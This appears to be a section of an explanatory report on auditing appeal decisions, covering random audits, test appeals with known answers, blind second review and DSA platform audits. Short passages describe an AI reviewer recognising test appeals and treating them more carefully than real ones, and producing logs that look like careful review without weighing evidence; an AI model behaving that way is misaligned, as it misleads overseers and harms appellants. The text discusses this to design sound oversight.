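An agency's own logs can contain signs that reviewers aren't properly considering appeals. A careful reviewer takes longer over 200 pages than over five, so if every file takes about the same time, probably nobody is reading the long ones. Another bad sign is a ruling that repeats the reasons in the original refusal letter when the appellant has sent new evidence. An agency can learn more by assigning appeals to reviewers at random and comparing their rulings. If one reviewer overturns 30% of 400 appeals and another overturns 5%, differences between the cases can't explain the gap, although someone still has to find out which reviewer is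 wrong. Logs without these signs are weak evidence of real review when the reviewer is an AI system, because it can open every page and vary its wording without weighing the evidence.

The design of the appeal form can also be a warning sign. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's appeals made it hard for users to explain why they disagreed or provide supporting evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *TikTok and Meta found to have breached DSA*. Meta denied breaking the law. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made Meta's promises of more accessible complaint systems legally binding and gave it four months to carry them out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). If more users then appeal and win, Meta's decisions won't necessarily have got worse.

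### Auditing the refusals that nobody appealed

In a *random audit*, an auditor picks refusals at random from the full list and has experts decide each one again. The result doesn't depend on who appealed, so neither a discouraging form nor a flood of AI-written appeals can distort it.

Suppose nobody appealed 100,000 of an agency's refusals. Auditors draw 1,000 of them and find that 60 were wrong. The estimated error rate p is 6%, and with a sample of n files the 95% interval is

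p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n] = 6% ± 1.5 points,

or about 4.5% to 7.5%. That means roughly 4,500 to 7,500 wrongly refused people, none of whom appear in the appeal figures.

The width of the interval depends mainly on how many files the auditors examine, so 1,000 files would give almost the same precision even if there were a million refusals. With six errors in only 100 files, the interval would run from about 3% to 12.5%. Halving the 1.5-point margin would take 4,000 files. Comparing samples of 1,000 files from two different years would usually detect a rise from 6% to 9%, but not one from 6% to 7%. If each file takes two hours, 1,000 files are about a year's work for one person.

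A sample that is large enough overall can still include too few people from a small group to estimate that group's error rate well. If nursing home residents make up 2% of those refused, a sample of 1,000 will include about 20 of them. Three errors among those 20 would give an error rate of 15%, with a confidence interval from 5% to 36%. Even if auditors found no errors, the group's true rate could be as high as 14%.

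The remedy is to draw extra files from the small group and then weight the results. Suppose auditors examine 500 residents' files and find 20% wrong, and 1,000 other files and find 5.7% wrong. The overall rate is

0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 5.7% ≈ 6%.

Pooling the 1,500 files would give 10.5%, which is far too high. The correct figure is 6%, but an agency that published only that figure would hide that it wrongly refuses residents at more than three times the rate for everyone else.

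### What an audit of American insurers found

The 13% error rate for Medicare Advantage refusals mentioned earlier comes from an audit of this kind, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). The inspector general collected every refusal that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019 and drew a random sample of 250 prior authorisation refusals, three of which turned out to be ineligible. From the other 247, it estimated that 13.3% of eligible refusals were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules (confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%), or between about 1,100 and 2,400 wrong refusals in that week. A separate sample of 183 refused payments for care that patients had already received gave an error rate of 18.1%.

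Within three months, the insurers in the prior authorisation sample had reversed only about a fifth of all the wrong refusals. They reversed every wrong refusal that someone appealed, so anyone looking only at those appeals would have thought the channel worked perfectly. The wrong refusals still in force after three months made up about 10.5% of all refusals. This is higher than the 7.6% calculated earlier from appeal rates, although the sample is too small to rule out the lower figure.

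The auditors took only 50 files from the two insurers with the most refusals and 120 from the nine with the fewest, because they didn't want to overburden the biggest companies with requests. Each file from the two biggest therefore represented about 104 refusals, and each from the nine smallest about 21, so the companies that refused the most care got the least scrutiny per refusal. Weighting corrects the estimate for the uneven sampling, but the interval is wider than it would have been with an even spread.

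The inspector general's 2026 study of nursing facilities covered a whole month of requests, but nobody decided those cases again, so it gives no error rate. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* reports that the office now plans to examine a sample of case files on care after a hospital stay. LeadingAge represents care providers, which earn more when insurers approve more stays. Medicare's regulator also checks samples of refusals in its yearly audits of insurers, but it doesn't calculate an error rate, so the audits can't show whether insurers are improving.

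### Who decides that a refusal was wrong?

In the 2022 audit, medical billing experts first checked each refusal against the coverage rules, and physicians reviewed the cases that depended on medical need. If a physician thought the care was unnecessary, the refusal usually stood, but a finding that it was necessary required the agreement of a panel of three. One physician's mistake was therefore more likely to uphold a refusal than to overturn one, so the 13.3% is more likely to be too low than too high. The insurers also supplied the files, and the inspector general could not check whether they had left anything out.

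The auditors also had to choose which rules to apply. One insurer had refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because its own criteria allowed one walking aid every five years, and the patient already had a cane. The auditors counted the refusal as wrong because Medicare's rule had no such limit, although the refusal was correct under the insurer's criteria. The inspector general could not tell whether the regulator would have objected to some refusals of this kind, because the guidance on insurers' own criteria was too vague.

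Auditors' mistakes can distort the result as well. Let e be the true error rate, c the share of wrong refusals that auditors recognise and f the share of correct refusals that they wrongly call errors. The audit will then report

measured error rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f.

With c at 80% and f at 2%, auditors would report a true rate of 6% as 6.7%, which is close enough. But they would report a true rate of 1% as 2.8%, because most of the refusals they call wrong are correct. An AI auditor can instead greatly underestimate the rate. The AI reviewer in the earlier example, which shared the first system's blind spot, caught only 24% of errors. If it did the audit and never called a correct refusal wrong, it would report a true rate of 6% as 1.4%. The 95% interval would not show this error, because it covers only random variation in which files are sampled. Auditors can estimate c and f by mixing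 in some files whose correct answer a panel has already settled.

A decision-maker can also game the audit. Some insurers corrected refusals while preparing the files that the inspector general had asked for. The inspector general left those corrections out of the reversal rate, since they might not have happened without the request. A less honest company could add a rationale to each file before handing it over. Auditors can prevent that by drawing the sample from an archive that an outside body holds, without telling the decision-maker beforehand which files they want. They should also sample requests marked as "withdrawn" or "incomplete", because an agency can hide refusals by relabelling them.

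### Auditing the procedure instead of the decisions

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to have yearly outside audits. The auditors mostly check whether a platform has followed the Act's procedures, and seldom decide users' complaints again.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the second round of these audits, covering 21 platforms and two search engines, with the first. Negative opinions fell from 11% to 6% across all duties, but rose from 15% to 24% for the duty to tell users promptly what the platform has decided about their complaint. Most of the problems with complaint handling involved delay. Delay harms users who are locked out of their accounts, but a platform can reduce it by giving each complaint less attention, and an auditor who checks only the dates will record that as an improvement.

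Auditors have also failed to assess compliance with some of the most important duties. In the first round, Ernst & Young gave no conclusion on two parts of Facebook's complaint system because the Commission was investigating them. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, argues that nothing in the Act permits this, and that an investigation is a reason to look harder. KPMG, itself one of the auditing firms, reports that investigations again kept the auditors from giving an overall opinion on Facebook or Instagram a year later.

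Where auditors did reach a conclusion, they often used the platform's own definitions. Facebook defined "timely" handling of a complaint as within 72 hours. The audit report that X (2025) published defines diligent, objective and proportionate enforcement of rules as "performed in accordance with X's policies". The auditor made inquiries, read those policies and passed X on that duty. A platform with unfair policies would pass this test as long as it followed them.

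The platforms also choose and pay their auditors, so every auditor knows that a client can leave. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did assess duties that the Commission was investigating, and gave several negative opinions. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (DSA Observatory, 2025) reports that X then hired another firm, while the other platforms kept theirs. X may have switched for other reasons, and an auditor doesn't always lose a client after a bad report. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) notes that FTI has now rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors two years in a row.

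### Test appeals with known answers

A random audit measures mistakes in the first decisions. A regulator can test whether reviewers catch those mistakes by filing appeals whose correct outcome it already knows.

Suppose 400 test appeals, half of them valid, are mixed in with an agency's 10,000 real ones. Reviewers grant 40 of the valid ones and four of the invalid ones, so they catch 20% of wrong refusals (give or take about 5.5 points) and reverse 2% of correct ones. These rates match those of the hurried reviewers in the earlier example, whose overturn rate fell to 3.8%. With these results, the agency could no longer blame the whole decline on weak appeals.

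Campaigners already do something similar. *Rights without reach* (2025), by the German organisation HateAid, describes a practical test of how platforms handle reports of illegal content and the complaints that follow. HateAid found that YouTube removed the smallest share of the content and X a large share, and that the complaint procedures had shortcomings. Holznagel suggests that the official auditors should also send platforms large numbers of reports and see how they respond, as testers did under an earlier German law.

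A capable AI reviewer might recognise test appeals because the invented claimant has no tax history, her doctor doesn't exist, or the appeals arrive in a batch. It could then handle them more carefully than real ones. This can happen even if nobody intends it, because managers who keep whichever version scores best on the tests may end up with one that is good at spotting them.

Testers can make this harder by adapting real closed cases, with the claimants' consent, and arranging for a real clinic to confirm the medical evidence. They should also spread the filings over the year and change the cases often. A fully realistic test would mean letting some of the 60 wronged people from the random audit appeal before telling the agency about its mistakes, but they would then wait longer for money they were owed. Landau and colleagues recommend piloting a system before launch and testing it again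 after any significant change. A regulator should add unannounced tests in between, because a system can perform well during an announced trial and badly afterwards.

### A second reviewer who doesn't know the result

In a blind second review, an agency gives a random sample of decided appeals to a new reviewer who can't see the first ruling, the first reviewer's name or the AI's recommendation. The agency hides these because people tend to follow advice even when it is wrong. The sample has to include both successful and failed appeals, because a reviewer who received only failed ones would know the first ruling without seeing it.

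Careful reviewers disagree about borderline cases, so a disagreement isn't proof of a mistake. An agency can measure the normal rate of disagreement by giving some files to two new reviewers. If they disagree with each other on 8% of files but with the original reviewers on 20%, the extra 12 percentage points need an explanation. If nearly all the disagreements with the original reviewers are over appeals they rejected, the original reviewers are probably too harsh.

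An AI system that prepares the case file can undermine the blinding. If its summary leaves out the surgeon's letter, the second reviewer will reach the same wrong answer, and the agreement will look like confirmation. The summary's emphasis or wording can also reveal the first result. The second reviewer should work from the original documents and, in some cases, phone the appellant to ask whether anything is missing. Another AI system is a poor choice of second reviewer unless people have checked how often it makes the same mistakes as the first system.

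Blind review can also show whether a reviewer treats test appeals differently. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 90% of the errors in test appeals, but blind reviewers find that it missed half of the errors in ordinary ones. Either the tests were too easy or the system recognised them, and in both cases the 90% figure doesn't show how well it handles real people's appeals.

### Checking what happens after a win

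A correct ruling doesn't help the person who appealed if the decision-maker ignores it, as many platforms do with rulings from outside dispute bodies. An auditor can detect this by following up with a random sample of people who won their appeals, checking, for example, whether a benefit claimant received the payment and the arrears, or whether a suspended user can log in and has her posts back.

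A decision-maker can game this by recording a ruling as "implemented" as soon as someone reopens the file. It can also restore an account, then suspend it again a few days later under a new reference number. The auditor should therefore count a ruling as implemented only if the appellant has what it granted, ask her or her bank as well as the agency, and check again after six months.

When one case reveals a fault, auditors also need to check whether similar cases were corrected. In the 2022 audit, one insurer had refused a $108 physical therapy claim because its software picked the wrong tax number for the provider. The insurer found the fault only after the inspector general asked for the file. It then paid the claim, reported that the same fault might have affected 163 other payment requests, and said it was working on an automated fix. That fix would protect future claims, but an auditor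 would still have to check whether the insurer paid the other 163. Abiri (2026) makes a related point in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, calling for remedies that correct the rules as well as individual outcomes.

The easiest way to cheat here is to define "similar" narrowly. For example, an insurer could list only claims from the same clinic when the fault affected every provider with more than one tax number. To catch this, auditors can run their own search of the decision records for every case that used the same data field or software version, then sample the cases the insurer left off its list.

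### Who should check, and what should they publish?

The body that runs these checks needs the power to demand files, and the organisation it checks should not be able to replace it. An inspector general or a national audit office meets both requirements for public benefits and insurance. For platforms, a regulator could assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on the industry, so that platforms could not shop for a lenient firm. Regulators should set the legal standard themselves, so that "timely" means the same thing at every company. Organisations that represent claimants can suggest which small groups need extra files checked, since they hear from people who gave up.

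Besides the numbers of complaints and reversals, EU law already requires platforms to publish the reasons for complaints and the median time taken to decide them. KPMG found that some reports left out the required accuracy figures for automated moderation, and that some failed to specify which suspensions were for unfounded complaints. A useful report would add:

- the error rate from a random audit, with its interval and the definition of an error
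- the share of valid and invalid test appeals that reviewers granted
- default decisions, withdrawals and rejections on formal grounds, each counted separately
- the share of winners who had received their remedy after six months, and the number of similar cases corrected.

Breaking down existing figures matters as much as adding new ones. Medicare Advantage insurers refuse less than 8% of all requests for prior authorisation, but 54% of those for inpatient rehabilitation and 65% for long-term care hospitals. Insurers don't yet have to report refusals by type of service. KFF reports that the regulator began a pilot this year and expects to require these data from 2027, but that they won't be available for several years. HHS OIG wants data on each request, including which contractor handled it. The regulator neither accepted nor rejected OIG's three other recommendations, which were to investigate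 why refusals and reversals for nursing facility care are so high and uneven.

Companies will object that some of this is commercially sensitive. In a dispute over access to documents about a very large platform, the European Ombudsman held that the Commission should have weighed such interests against the public's interest in scrutinising the platform's compliance. But some details should stay secret. Publishing live test appeals would help reviewers recognise them, and a table with only three people in a cell could reveal who those people are. A regulator can publish its methods immediately, release the test appeals after retiring them, and combine several years of results for the smallest groups.
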